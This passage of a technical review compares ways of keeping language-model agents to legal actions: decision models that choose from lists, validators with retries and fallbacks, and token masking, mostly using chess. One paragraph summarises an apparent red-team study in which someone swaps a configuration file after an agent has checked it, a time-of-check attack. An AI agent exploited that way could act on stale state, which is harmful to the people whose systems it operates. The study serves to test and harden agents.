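and the program normally takes the most probable one. In chess, $s$ would be the position, $q$ might be "Which move is best for White?", and $C$ would be the legal action set. Many of these models can also answer yes-or-no questions and give a grade on a scale.

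Like a decision model, an ordinary classifier such as a spam filter returns a probability for each label. Rahimi and colleagues point out that a classifier's developers largely fix its labels in advance, while a decision model takes a new set with each request. A chess program can therefore give the model a different list of legal moves every turn without retraining it.

The definition of a decision model covers several designs. Many open models score options by the probabilities of their letters, as SanSi does. Jeva-4B encodes each option separately, so the order of the list cannot affect its scores. Rahimi and colleagues describe AnyJev, which gives an existing language model this kind of interface without changing its main weights. A language model is therefore already a simple decision model if a program reads its probabilities for numbered options. Purpose-built decision models mostly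 add training for the task.

Answering in one pass limits how much work the model can do before it chooses. Gan and colleagues tested this with chains of statements. In a typical chain, one person is honest, a second vouches for the first, and a third calls the second a liar. The model must decide whether the last speaker tells the truth. Jev, a commercial decision model, was right every time on one-step chains and 62.5% of the time on three-step chains. On chains of six or more steps, it did no better than guessing.

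SanSi tries to relax this limit by running the same layers of the network up to eight times before reading the answer. On chains of 9 to 16 steps, longer than any it was trained on, it was right 72.6% of the time. A single-pass model with three times as many parameters, trained on the same data, scored 50%, which is chance. Running the layers eight times took 7.7 times as much computing time as running them once.

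### From text games to commercial services

The idea of ranking permitted actions is older than today's language models. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces decision models back to work on ranking the commands a text game would accept and the skills a robot could carry out. The text-game network published by He and colleagues in 2016 read descriptions of the scene and each available command, then estimated how much reward each command would bring. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to score the description of each skill as a next step, then multiplied that score by an estimate of whether the robot could carry out the skill from where it stood.

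In September 2026, the start-up TypeSafe AI began selling a general service that picks from a list of options. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), announced its first decision model, Jev, in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. Almeida writes that Jev gives up generating text and "can't hallucinate". The claim about hallucination is true in a narrow sense, because Jev can only return an option from the list it was given, but Jev can still pick the wrong one.

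OpenAI announced a competing service, the Decisions API, on September 29 and later opened it to all customers. The service uses an adapted version of OpenAI's small model Luna, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The head of OpenAI's API said this cut the delay on some tasks from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues also list Microsoft-Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1, which accepts images as well as text. Cloudflare and Perplexity have released open models that anyone can run. Liquid's larger D1 Ultra and Base Lab's Elephant-1 led the two public rankings that UA.News mentions, in which OpenAI's service came eighth and fourteenth.

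Real-time games are a natural use for these models. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI открыла новый API* describes JevMan, a benchmark in which a model plays Pac-Man and has a few hundred milliseconds to choose a direction at each junction. The newest version of Jev ranked first.

### How fast they choose, and how often they are right

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) compared 14 decision models, three language models that scored the full text of every option, and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The tasks came from household text games, customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. Each request listed every permitted action, and the model had to choose which to take next. The median time per request ranged from 27 to 225 milliseconds across the decision models and from 317 to 947 milliseconds across the models that scored full texts. It was 2.3 seconds for the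 reasoning model.

| Model | How it chooses | Median time | Slowest 5% take at least | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | Decision model | 27 ms | 70 ms | 16.6% |
| Cygnet | Decision model | 57 ms | 698 ms | 68.3% |
| Eikos-27B | Decision model | 114 ms | 1.1 s | 79.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions | Decision model | 151 ms | 198 ms | 70.6% |
| Jev | Decision model | 206 ms | 291 ms | 76.3% |
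| Gemma-4-31B | Scores full texts | 398 ms | 3.5 s | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Scores full texts | 947 ms | 12.6 s | 79.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Reasons first | 2.3 s | 5.8 s | 88.4% |

The figure of 27 milliseconds comes from Laya, a small model that can read only 512 tokens and chose the right action in about one case in six. The decision models that were right more than half the time were slower, with medians from 57 to 225 milliseconds. The comparison is also uneven, because some models ran on the researchers' own hardware and others over the internet. Several of the times, including those for OpenAI Decisions and Eikos-27B, are estimates from other runs.

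Jev was about 11 times as fast as the reasoning model at the median and cost about 73 times less per decision. Rahimi and colleagues measured smaller speed gains on two wireless tasks. Jev's median response was up to 8.5 times faster than those of the language models they tested on one task and more than 3.5 times faster on the other. The speedup depends on the workload and on the model used for comparison, but none of these independent tests came near Almeida's claim that Jev is 100 times faster than existing language models.

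Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model that scored the full text of each option, was the most accurate of the fast systems, at 81.1%. Decider-chat-31B, which reads option letters from the same model, takes only about 68 milliseconds but was right in 71.9% of cases. Part of that gap may be because it cuts off inputs after about 4,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B did about as well as Eikos-27B, a version of it trained to make decisions. These results suggest that decision models gain much more in speed than in accuracy.

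SO-Arena is a broader test, covering 21 models and 2,919 tasks in 11 areas. Its overall score is based mainly on the hardest tasks in each area. Two reasoning models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 82.3 and 79.7. The best decision models, GLiDE and KnowLine-31B, both scored 70.2, while Jev scored 60.4 and OpenAI Decisions scored 53.6. OpenAI Decisions runs on Luna, so a single fast pass seems to score about 26 points lower than letting a closely related model reason first.

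The gap between GLiDE and Luna came mainly from mathematics, science and code, which need several dependent steps. In SO-Arena's hardest tool-use tasks, the model chose each action from a menu and saw the result before choosing again. The decision model Decider-27B completed 67% of these tasks, compared with 66% for GPT-6 Sol and 68% for Luna. On the hardest web tasks, the three scored 50%, 53% and 48% respectively. These results are the best evidence for choosing from a list, because they suggest that an agent that routes requests and calls tools may perform almost as well without the reasoning. Chess is probably more like the mathematics tasks, since a good move often depends on a sequence of replies.

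### When no usable list exists

All three methods need a complete list of options. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves. One household game state in Li, Krishnan and Padman's tests had 31 permitted actions, and most of the models could handle a list of that length, but Quyet-1.0-Large accepts at most ten options, so it could not answer any question from that game. Dota 2's list of more than 1.8 million actions would be far too long for any of these models to read.

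A designer can divide a long list into groups. When a web form field in SO-Arena had more than 64 possible values, the model first picked a group and then a value from that group. This keeps each list short, but if the model picks the wrong group, the right value is no longer available. If each of two choices is right 95% of the time, both are right about 90% of the time. The model must also choose a group before it compares individual options, much as the masked model chooses "N" before it has information about which knight moves are legal.

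Some actions cannot be listed because they have free parameters. An agent that sends an email must write the message, and a payment may be for any amount. Rahimi and colleagues give the example of radio waveforms, which consist of many continuous values, and recommend leaving them to specialised programs unless a designer can break the task into a few limited choices.

Benchmarks avoid this problem with methods that a real agent can't always use. Li, Krishnan and Padman filled in the open parts of tool calls with values from the environment or a database. SO-Arena let models enter only text that already appeared in the task or on the web page, and left out tasks that required free writing. These methods work for a booking number that the customer has already given, but not for a reply to a complaint. Masking is more flexible because a grammar can fix the format of an action and still allow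 any text in a field. An agent could also choose a tool from a list and then write its parameters under a mask.

### The order of the list and missing answers

A model that picks from a list may respond to the order as well as the content. To measure this, Li, Dong and colleagues showed each SO-Arena question in its original order and in 12 others. If $A$ is the share of reorderings in which the model keeps its original answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected from random picks, then its stability is

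$$S = \frac{A - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Random picks give a stability of 0 and complete consistency gives 1. With four options, a model that keeps its answer 85% of the time has a stability of $(0.85 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.8$.

Fourteen of the 18 decision models scored above 0.8. OpenAI Decisions and two small models scored between 0.68 and 0.72, and Laya scored 0.35. Models changed their answers much more often on questions they had got wrong, so order seems to matter most when a model has no clear preference. A chess program that always lists moves in the same order could therefore favour the same kinds of move in unclear positions. Shuffling the list would vary which moves the bias favours. One of the tested models, Sieve-31B-v3, scores each list in two orders.

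Another problem is that the list may not contain the right answer. A chess engine's list is complete, but someone has to design the menu for a web or tool agent and may leave out the action it needs. The probabilities still sum to one, so some option will still rank highest. SO-Arena tested whether models could detect a missing answer by asking each question twice, once with the correct option removed, and comparing the probabilities they gave that no option was correct. Scores ranged from close to 0, which is chance, to about 0.8 out of 1. Models with similar accuracy had widely different scores, so a designer has to test this ability separately or include options such as "none of these" and "ask the user".

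### What the probabilities are worth

Decision models are useful partly because a program can act on their confidence. Rahimi and colleagues suggest carrying out confident decisions at once and sending doubtful ones to a slower reasoning model or another program. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that options it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Softmax turns any set of logits into probabilities that sum to one, so the sum is not evidence of calibration.

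Training can encourage calibration through a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. One example is the Brier score. If an option is right with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected penalty for that option is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Exaggerating confidence therefore costs the model on average. TypeSafe reports that it trained Jev specifically for calibrated decisions, whereas РБК-Украина reports that OpenAI adapted Luna rather than build a specially calibrated model.

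The usual test sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. If a model is 90% confident on average in 100 choices and gets 70 of them right, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Li, Krishnan and Padman found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6% across the systems they tested.

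With an error near the top of that range, a rule such as "play the move if confidence is above 90%" could let through many bad choices. More computation does not necessarily help. In SanSi, calibration improved over the first three runs through the layers, then confidence kept rising after most answers had settled. A designer therefore has to set the threshold from measured results for the model and task, and check it again when the agent meets unfamiliar situations.

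## The case for letting the model answer freely and checking the move afterwards

A designer can also let the model write freely and put a validator, a program that accepts or rejects finished actions, between the model and the environment. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that connects the model to its task. In its simplest form, the harness is a loop that calls the model and rejects unacceptable answers. Such a loop could have saved many games in a chess competition on Kaggle's Game Arena, where the paper reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses.

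### From a rejected move to a legal one

In the casual game described earlier, ChatGPT-5 tried to capture a rook on e7 although a bishop was in the way. With a validator, that turn might have gone as follows:

1. The model reasons in prose and ends its answer with Rxe7+.
2. The parser finds the move in the text. If it finds none, the answer is malformed, and the program asks for the correct format.
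3. The validator looks for Rxe7+ in the legal action set and does not find it.
4. The program adds an error message to the conversation and asks again.
5. The model answers Rxc7, which is legal, and the rule engine plays it, even though it is a bad move.

The loop needs a limit because a model may never produce a legal answer. At the limit, the program can end the game as a forfeit or play a fallback action, which is a legal action it chooses itself.

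The error message can include information besides the fact that the move was illegal. In Kolasani and colleagues' chess tests, it repeats the rejected move and gives the position in FEN. The position is new information for a model that has not asked to see the board, and FEN also includes castling rights, which the board display omits. If the model's answer is unreadable, the message instead lists the three available commands.

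*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer chain of checks for Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves. A parser extracts the action. A second program then removes or rejects text that should not enter the game, such as the model's private reasoning or a leaked role. Finally, a validator checks whether the player's role and the phase of the game permit the action. If parsing or validation fails, the system chooses a safe legal action where it can and records the failure.

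### Why leave the decoder alone

A validator needs only the model's text, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 language models over more than 800 games by checking their answers, and accessed most of the models through their providers' ordinary interfaces.

The model can also reason at length before it gives a move. Liu and colleagues allowed reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens per answer and asked only that the final move appear between two tags. Masking only the final move would allow the same reasoning, so this is an advantage only over masking the whole answer.

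When answers are long, though, every retry takes many tokens and much time. In Kolasani and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 used about 5,000 tokens per move at medium effort, so a second attempt could use thousands more. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to answer within the ten-minute limit at higher effort settings, and a longer limit did not solve the problem.

Supporters also value the record that illegal attempts leave. Under a mask, ChatGPT-5 would have played some legal move, and the game record would not have shown that it had overlooked the bishop. A masking program could log the feasible mass at each step, which would show when the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens, but an illegal attempt such as "Rxe7+" is much easier to interpret.

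Kolasani and colleagues used such records to find out why games broke down. In 62% of the errors they counted, the program could not extract a command from the model's answer. The other 38% were illegal moves. This suggested that many models needed help with the format more than with the rules. In a follow-up test, the program collected proposals from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, and another GPT-4.1 model wrote the final command. The share of games that finished normally rose from 62% for DeepSeek-R1 alone to 100%. The score against a random player, counting draws as half, rose from 32% to 63%.

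A validator also has the advantage of checking complete actions, whereas a mask has to check unfinished ones. It can run tests on a whole computer program, or compare the amount in a complete payment instruction with the account balance.

### The cost of trying until a move is legal

The simplest retry discards the illegal answer and sends the original prompt again. Let $m$ be the legal mass, the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to complete legal actions in this state. If each try is independent, the first legal answer comes on try $k$ with probability $(1-m)^{k-1}m$, and the expected number of tries is

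$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-m)^{k-1}m = \frac{1}{m}$$

When the model gives legal moves a total probability of 0.42, the program needs 2.4 tries on average to get one, and when that total is 0.02, it needs 50. Retrying takes more computation and time, but the accepted moves keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them.

If the program allows $n$ tries, the probability that all of them fail is $(1-m)^n$, where $m$ is the legal mass. With three tries, this is about 20% at a legal mass of 0.42 and 94% at 0.02. For at least a 95% chance of success, the program must allow 6 tries at 0.42 and 149 at 0.02.

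The average legal rate can greatly understate how many tries a move takes. Suppose the legal mass is 0.9 in half of the positions and 0.02 in the other half. The average is 0.46, which seems to imply about 2.2 tries per move. The real average is $(1/0.9 + 1/0.02)/2$, or about 26, because the hard positions account for nearly all the tries. Pleiss and colleagues' results on unfamiliar positions suggest that this kind of unevenness is likely in practice.

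The success of retrying also depends on temperature. At temperature 0, the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, so retrying does not help. A low temperature has nearly the same effect when the model's most likely answer is illegal. In the earlier rook example, the illegal "xe" was the most likely continuation after "R". If the model always begins with "R" and completes the legal continuations correctly, it needs about 3 tries at temperature 1 but about 148 at temperature 0.2, the setting that Liu and colleagues used. Independent resampling therefore works best with more randomness than benchmarks usually use.

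### How an error message changes the odds

Most agents do not repeat the original prompt. They add the failed answer and an error message, so the second try starts from a different text and has a different legal mass. The formula $1/m$ no longer applies. If $m_i$ is the legal mass on try $i$, given everything written so far, the probability that three tries all fail along a particular sequence of answers is

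$$(1-m_1)(1-m_2)(1-m_3)$$

Suppose $m_1$ is 0.42. If the message raises the next two values to 0.8, all three tries fail about 2% of the time. If the model tends to repeat its mistake and the values drop to 0.1, all three fail about 47% of the time. Three independent tries, each with a value of 0.42, would all fail about 20% of the time.

Error messages probably work best for malformed answers, because the model can be told exactly what to change. In ChessArena's games, 51% of o3's answers were unreadable and only 47% were legal moves. If each attempt had been independent, o3 would have failed six times in a row on about 2% of moves, and would have forfeited more than half of its games if they lasted 40 moves. Yet o3 had the highest rating of any language model in the competition. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models often corrected their format on a later attempt, which would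 explain why o3 did better than this estimate suggests.

A misread board is harder to correct with a message. "Rxe7+ is illegal" rules out one move but doesn't show that a bishop is on c7, so the model may propose other moves that depend on the same error. A message that names the broken rule or restates the position is more likely to help.

### Forfeits and fallback actions

Liu and colleagues allow five retries before a forfeit. Of 1,218 games, about 31% ended because a model could not supply a legal move, more than the 25% that ended in checkmate. A player that chose legal moves at random won mostly by forfeit and earned a rating of 1524, above the 1483 of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model that received the list of legal moves. These ratings measure both chess skill and the ability to deliver a usable answer, so a higher retry limit could change the order.

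A fallback action lets the agent continue, which matters more when it operates a real system than in a benchmark. But the program then makes a decision in the model's place, so anyone evaluating the agent needs to know how often this happens. Gao and colleagues log every fallback. In one set of 200 Werewolf games, they counted 28 fallbacks among 11,724 decisions (0.24%), or about one every seven games.

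Even a low rate of failed actions can bias a comparison if the consequences differ between players. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed action by the witch, who can poison one player, may turn into a harmless skip. If one werewolf fails to name a victim, the other werewolves may still do so. Gao and colleagues therefore compare error and fallback rates between experiments before interpreting a change in win rates as a change in strategy.

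The rules also limit the fallbacks available when a model chooses an illegal move. Werewolf often lets a player skip an action, but a chess player has to move. Jain and Kumar's Ludo program substituted a random legal move, which in chess could give away a queen. Stockfish could supply a much better move, but the result would then partly reflect Stockfish's play. For an agent that handles payments, the safest fallback may be to do nothing and ask a person.

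### Listing the legal moves without enforcing them

A program can reduce the number of retries by listing the legal moves in the prompt and letting the model answer freely. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 positions from ChessArena games, using models from 2025 that could all reason before answering. They counted a move as a "top move" if Stockfish ranked it among the best three.

| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top move, with list | Top move, without |
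|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 59.3% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The list of legal moves helped every model follow the rules, and helped the weaker ones most, but it did not always improve the choice of move. Even with the list, Qwen3-8B found top moves no more often than random legal play, which found them 14.8% of the time. Three of the stronger models found top moves about three percentage points more often without the list, despite making more illegal moves. These differences may be noise, but a long list could also distract a model that already reads the board well.

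DeepSeek-R1's perfect score does not mean that the list had made illegal moves impossible. In full games with the list, 1.4% of its answers were still illegal. The results from full games also separate unreadable answers from illegal ones:

| Model | Unreadable, with list | Unreadable, without | Illegal, with list | Illegal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.8% | 38.5% | 0.5% | 9.2% |
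| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 2.1% | 16.9% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 40.8% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list of legal moves nearly eliminated illegal moves but left almost a third of its answers unreadable. A designer who looked only at the combined failure rate might conclude that the list had done little. In Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct's games, illegal moves were the more common failure even with the list, making up 44% of its answers, while 15% were unreadable.

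Kolasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in games against a random player. When the program put the list in every prompt instead of waiting for the model to request it, o4-mini's score at low effort rose from 73% to 93%, and Grok 3 Mini's rose from 62% to 68%. In a separate comparison with the board in FEN, removing the list reduced o4-mini's score from 95% to 87% and Grok 3 Mini's from 63% to 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 games. In the game logs, Kolasani and colleagues also found models that requested the list, received it, and then chose a move that was not on it.

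### Training a model to make legal moves

Training can raise the legal mass, so that the validator rejects fewer answers. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, which, without a list of legal moves, made a legal move in only 9.8% of positions. They first trained it on discussions of chess and on worked answers from larger models, keeping only those whose final move was among Stockfish's top three. They also included 652 conversations in which a model corrected itself after an illegal or malformed answer. This stage raised the legal rate to 66.3%, still without a list.

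They then used reinforcement learning on 56,000 positions. The model wrote eight answers for each position, and a program scored them:

$$R = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{legal}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{top}}$$

Each $r$ is 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 otherwise. An illegal move in the correct format scores 0.1, an ordinary legal move 0.4 and a top move 1. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top moves, training collapsed, probably because the model was rewarded too rarely to learn. The smaller rewards for format and legality gave it something to learn from in most answers.

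The legal rate without a list rose from 9.8% to 87.6%. With independent resampling, this would lower the minimum average number of tries per move from about 10 to about 1.1. In full games without the list, however, 31% of the trained model's answers were still illegal, and its rating was about the same as the random player's.

With the list, however, reinforcement learning raised the share of top moves from 23.4% to 40.2% but lowered the legal rate from 96.9% to 92.9%. The reward may be part of the reason. Suppose a model thinks a move is equally likely to be a top move or illegal. The expected reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, which is more than the 0.4 for a safe but ordinary move. A designer who wants fewer illegal moves can increase the legality reward, but a trained model still needs a validator.

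### Having the model write the checker

Checking moves requires a program that implements the rules. Several exist for chess, but many environments lack one, and Lou and colleagues argue that writing one by hand for every new game is laborious and produces brittle code. They instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the checker, using only a description of the game and the environment's responses to attempted moves.

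The model writes two functions, one that proposes a move for a given board and one that checks whether a given move is legal. The program plays the proposed moves in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops when the code fails or makes an illegal move. The model then receives up to five of the failures and corrects the code. It must revise both functions if the checker accepted the illegal move, but only the function that proposes moves if the checker correctly rejected it.

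Because a revision can make the code worse, the program keeps earlier versions in a tree and uses Thompson sampling to choose which one to revise next. This method usually picks the most promising version but sometimes tries others whose potential is still uncertain. Training stops when all the moves are legal or time runs out.

Lou and colleagues tested this on 145 text games, including chess, checkers and Sudoku, after removing any lists of available moves from the prompts. Training took 14.5 rounds on average in the 32 games they studied most closely, and 64 rounds for chess. In new test runs with the finished code, every move was legal in all 145 games.

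During real play, the language model proposes a move and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again with a warning that its last action was illegal. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with this harness won 56% of the time against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%. In 16 one-player games, the harness raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

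With the harness, the rate of legal moves in real play was often much higher than before, but it remained below 100% in seven of the one-player games. It rose from 68.0% to 98.3% in Peg Jump and from 84.7% to 96.6% in the Fifteen Puzzle. The perfect test results came from moves that the code had proposed. A language model may propose stranger moves, including illegal ones that did not come up in testing and that the checker wrongly accepts.

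Lou and colleagues also trained a version in which code chooses every move without calling the language model during the game. It made only legal moves in the 16 one-player games and had an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average depends heavily on a few games, such as Peg Jump and the Fifteen Puzzle. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the code in three. Lou and colleagues did not try this version on two-player games, where a player must also anticipate an opponent.

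A model-written checker can also fail by rejecting legal moves, which is harder to notice because the record still contains only legal play. Both revision rules begin with an illegal move, so neither directly corrects a checker that is too strict. In chess, such a checker might never permit *en passant*, so the agent would never play it. A designer could look for this error by trying some rejected moves in a copy of the environment.

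## What each method guarantees, and on what conditions

Masking is proven to make every finished answer a legal move, but the proof depends on conditions that an agent outside a chess program can easily violate.

Let $L$ be the rule engine's list of legal moves, written as text, and suppose it contains at least one move. As before, the mask allows a token only if adding it leaves text that begins some move in $L$, and it allows the end marker only if the text is a complete move in $L$. Any finished answer is therefore in $L$, and the model always has at least one allowed token.

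The proof is by induction on the number of tokens. The empty text begins every move in $L$. Suppose that after $t$ tokens the text $u_t$ begins some move in $L$. If $u_t$ is that whole move, the mask allows the end marker. If not, the mask allows the token for the move's next character, provided the vocabulary contains every character as a token. Appending any allowed token gives a text $u_{t+1}$ that also begins some move in $L$, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

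Alpay and Senturk prove the guarantee about finished answers for any context-free grammar, and it needs only the rule for the end marker. The rule for ordinary tokens keeps the model from getting stuck, so an agent that breaks it usually ends up with no move. Neither rule ensures that the model ever stops writing. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which applies masking to computer programs, likewise limits its guarantee to the decoding procedure and excludes termination and the program's meaning.

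### Dead ends and token limits

A dead end is a partial answer that the mask allows but that can't be completed into a legal answer. Suppose again that the legal moves are Nf3, Nd2 and Rd1, and that the mask checks the piece and the file separately. The model may then write "Rf", because a rook can move and a knight can reach the f-file. No legal move begins with "Rf", so the program must either stop or let an illegal move through. A prefix tree of complete legal moves has no dead ends, because every point in it leads to a legal move. Dead ends can occur when there are too many permitted answers to list and the program has to judge unfinished text in some other way.

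*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) studies this in a model that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning. A graph can refer to a concept that the model has not written yet, and the answer cannot end until that concept appears. Zhang defines the distance to acceptance, $d(z)$, as the fewest further tokens needed to complete a valid answer from state $z$. At a dead end, $d(z)$ is infinite. With $b$ tokens left before a length limit, the model can finish only if $d(z) \le b$, which an ordinary mask does not check.

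With a limit of 68 tokens, long enough for about 90% of the reference answers, ordinary masking left 74 of 1,132 graphs unfinished. Zhang's alternative keeps in reserve a complete ending that it has already checked and that fits in the remaining tokens. It uses the model's top-ranked token if it can find another such ending after that token. Otherwise, it writes the next token of the reserve ending. This method completed all 1,132 graphs.

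For simpler formats, a program can work out the distances in advance. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, allows a token $v$ only if

$$d(\delta(z, v)) \le b - 1$$

where $\delta(z, v)$ is the state after that token. Under tight limits, all 90 test outputs were valid with this rule and 3 of 90 without it. Asadulaev also proves that no less restrictive rule gives the same guarantee.

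An action completed to fit the length limit can still be wrong. If an agent is writing a payment of 1000 digit by digit and has room for only three digits and a closing bracket, the rule forces it to close the bracket after 100. It is safer to set the limit well above the length of any reasonable action.

Chess moves are short, so Ma and Hu's limit of ten tokens was ample. A tighter limit could cut "O-O-O" to "O-O", which is a different move and possibly an illegal one. A program should therefore treat an answer without an end marker as a failure, even if it looks like a move.

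### Answers that never end

Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, had a language model write scripts for new abilities in a computer game. Their mask tracked variable names and types as well as the grammar. They prove that any finished script will run without errors and stop, but not that the model will finish writing one. They ended any attempt that passed 1,500 tokens, and all of their method's failures were unfinished scripts.

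In one of these failures, the model began a comment, which the scripting language did not allow. Many languages mark a comment with two slashes. The mask allowed the first slash, because a single slash means division, but blocked the second. The model then continued the division and produced many lines of pointless arithmetic. In another failure, the model wrote "return true and", added a condition, and then kept nesting copies of the same code.

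Every token in these answers obeyed the mask, and a valid ending may have been only a few tokens away, but the model assigned too little probability to the tokens leading there. If the model stays in a loop with probability $r$ at each token, the probability that it is still looping after $n$ tokens is $r^n$. At $r = 0.999$ and $n = 1{,}500$, that is about 22%. Repetition also tends to make further repetition more likely, so $r$ may rise as the loop continues, and greedy decoding never leaves the loop if a token that exits it is never the most probable one.

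Much simpler formats have the same weakness. Li, Rahili and Zhao mention JSON generators that wrote blank space indefinitely, because JSON permits any amount of it between items. The developers of the Outlines library responded by allowing only a single space. A finite list of chess moves cannot cause endless repetition if the mask also limits the spaces around the move.

### Wrong rules, changed states and empty lists

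The proof concerns the engine's list of legal moves in state $s$, $\hat{L}(s)$, which may differ from the true list, $L(s)$. Masking ensures that the move is in $\hat{L}(s)$, so it is certain to be legal only if $\hat{L}(s) \subseteq L(s)$. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to keep learning agents within safety rules, states a similar condition for every method it covers. Whether a method limits the agent's options or corrects its choice, it needs an accurate model of the parts of the system that matter for safety.

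A list that was correct when the engine computed it can also be out of date by the time the program carries out the move. A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but a shared file or a web page may not. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) wrote 66 tasks to test language-model agents for it. In one kind of attack, someone swaps a configuration file after the agent has checked it. Lilienthal and Hong tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that less could happen between check and use. Together, the three measures lowered the rate of these flaws in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change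 between an agent's plan and its click.

The state is more likely to change before the action runs with masking than with a late check, because the engine lists the legal actions before the model starts to write, and a reasoning model may take minutes. A validator that runs just before the action leaves a shorter gap. To close the gap, the system must either prevent changes between the check and the action, or give each state a version number and refuse any action prepared for an older version. A masked agent that works on shared data should have this final check as well.

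*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies grammars that gain new structure after the model has written part of its answer. The text so far can still lead to a valid answer if the change only adds permitted answers, but it may not if the change removes some.

The induction also fails at its first step if no action is legal. The mask then blocks every token, and the rescaling divides by zero. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), a mathematical study of a faster form of constrained decoding, avoids the problem by assuming that some allowed token always has positive probability. A working program has to handle this case. In chess, an empty list of legal moves means checkmate or stalemate, so the program should end the game without calling the model. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy when its rules permit no action.

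### The same assurance from a validator

A validator with a fallback action can also keep every illegal action from reaching the environment. If the model proposes $a$ and the fallback is $f(s)$, the program executes

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in L(s) \\ f(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As long as the fallback is in $L(s)$, the executed action is legal in both cases, whatever the model writes. A truncated answer, an endless one or no answer counts as a failure, and the program plays the fallback once its time limit expires. Masking also needs a fallback if the agent must always act, because it does not guarantee that the model will finish. Both methods can fail if the rules are wrong, the state has changed or the list of legal actions is empty.

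Reinforcement learning researchers described this correspondence before anyone applied it to language models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes a preemptive shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions, from a post-posed shield, which corrects the agent's choice. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-posed shield by picking one action from the preemptive shield's list, which requires no extra information.

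Retries alone do not guarantee a valid answer. When Zhang trained a model on only 600 sentences and sampled eight unconstrained answers for each test sentence, 10.2% of the sentences had no valid answer among the eight. That is 13 times the share expected if failures were independent, because the same sentences failed repeatedly.

The methods do differ in which legal action they play. Suppose a validator allows $n$ independent tries. Let $P(a)$ be the model's probability of writing the legal move $a$, $m$ the legal mass, and $f(a)$ the probability that the fallback picks $a$. The program then plays $a$ with probability

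$$\left(1-(1-m)^n\right)\frac{P(a)}{m} + (1-m)^n f(a)$$

In the earlier example of three tries at a legal mass of 0.42, the fallback would therefore choose about one move in five. With a mask, the model chooses every finished move, although the mask can change the model's preferences among them.

Under greedy decoding, masking from the start and correcting a free answer afterward can produce exactly the same move. Zhang proves that the masked and unconstrained answers agree up to the first token the mask would reject. A program can therefore let the model write freely, keep the answer if it is legal, and otherwise regenerate it under the mask from the first rejected token.

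Li, Rahili and Zhao apply a similar idea to each token. Their program draws a token, checks it, and draws another only if the check fails. In one test, it produced 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 with no constraint. Two methods that prepare the full set of allowed tokens in advance produced 2.0 and 1.5 tokens per second. Their preparation was mostly wasted because the rules changed after almost every piece of the script.

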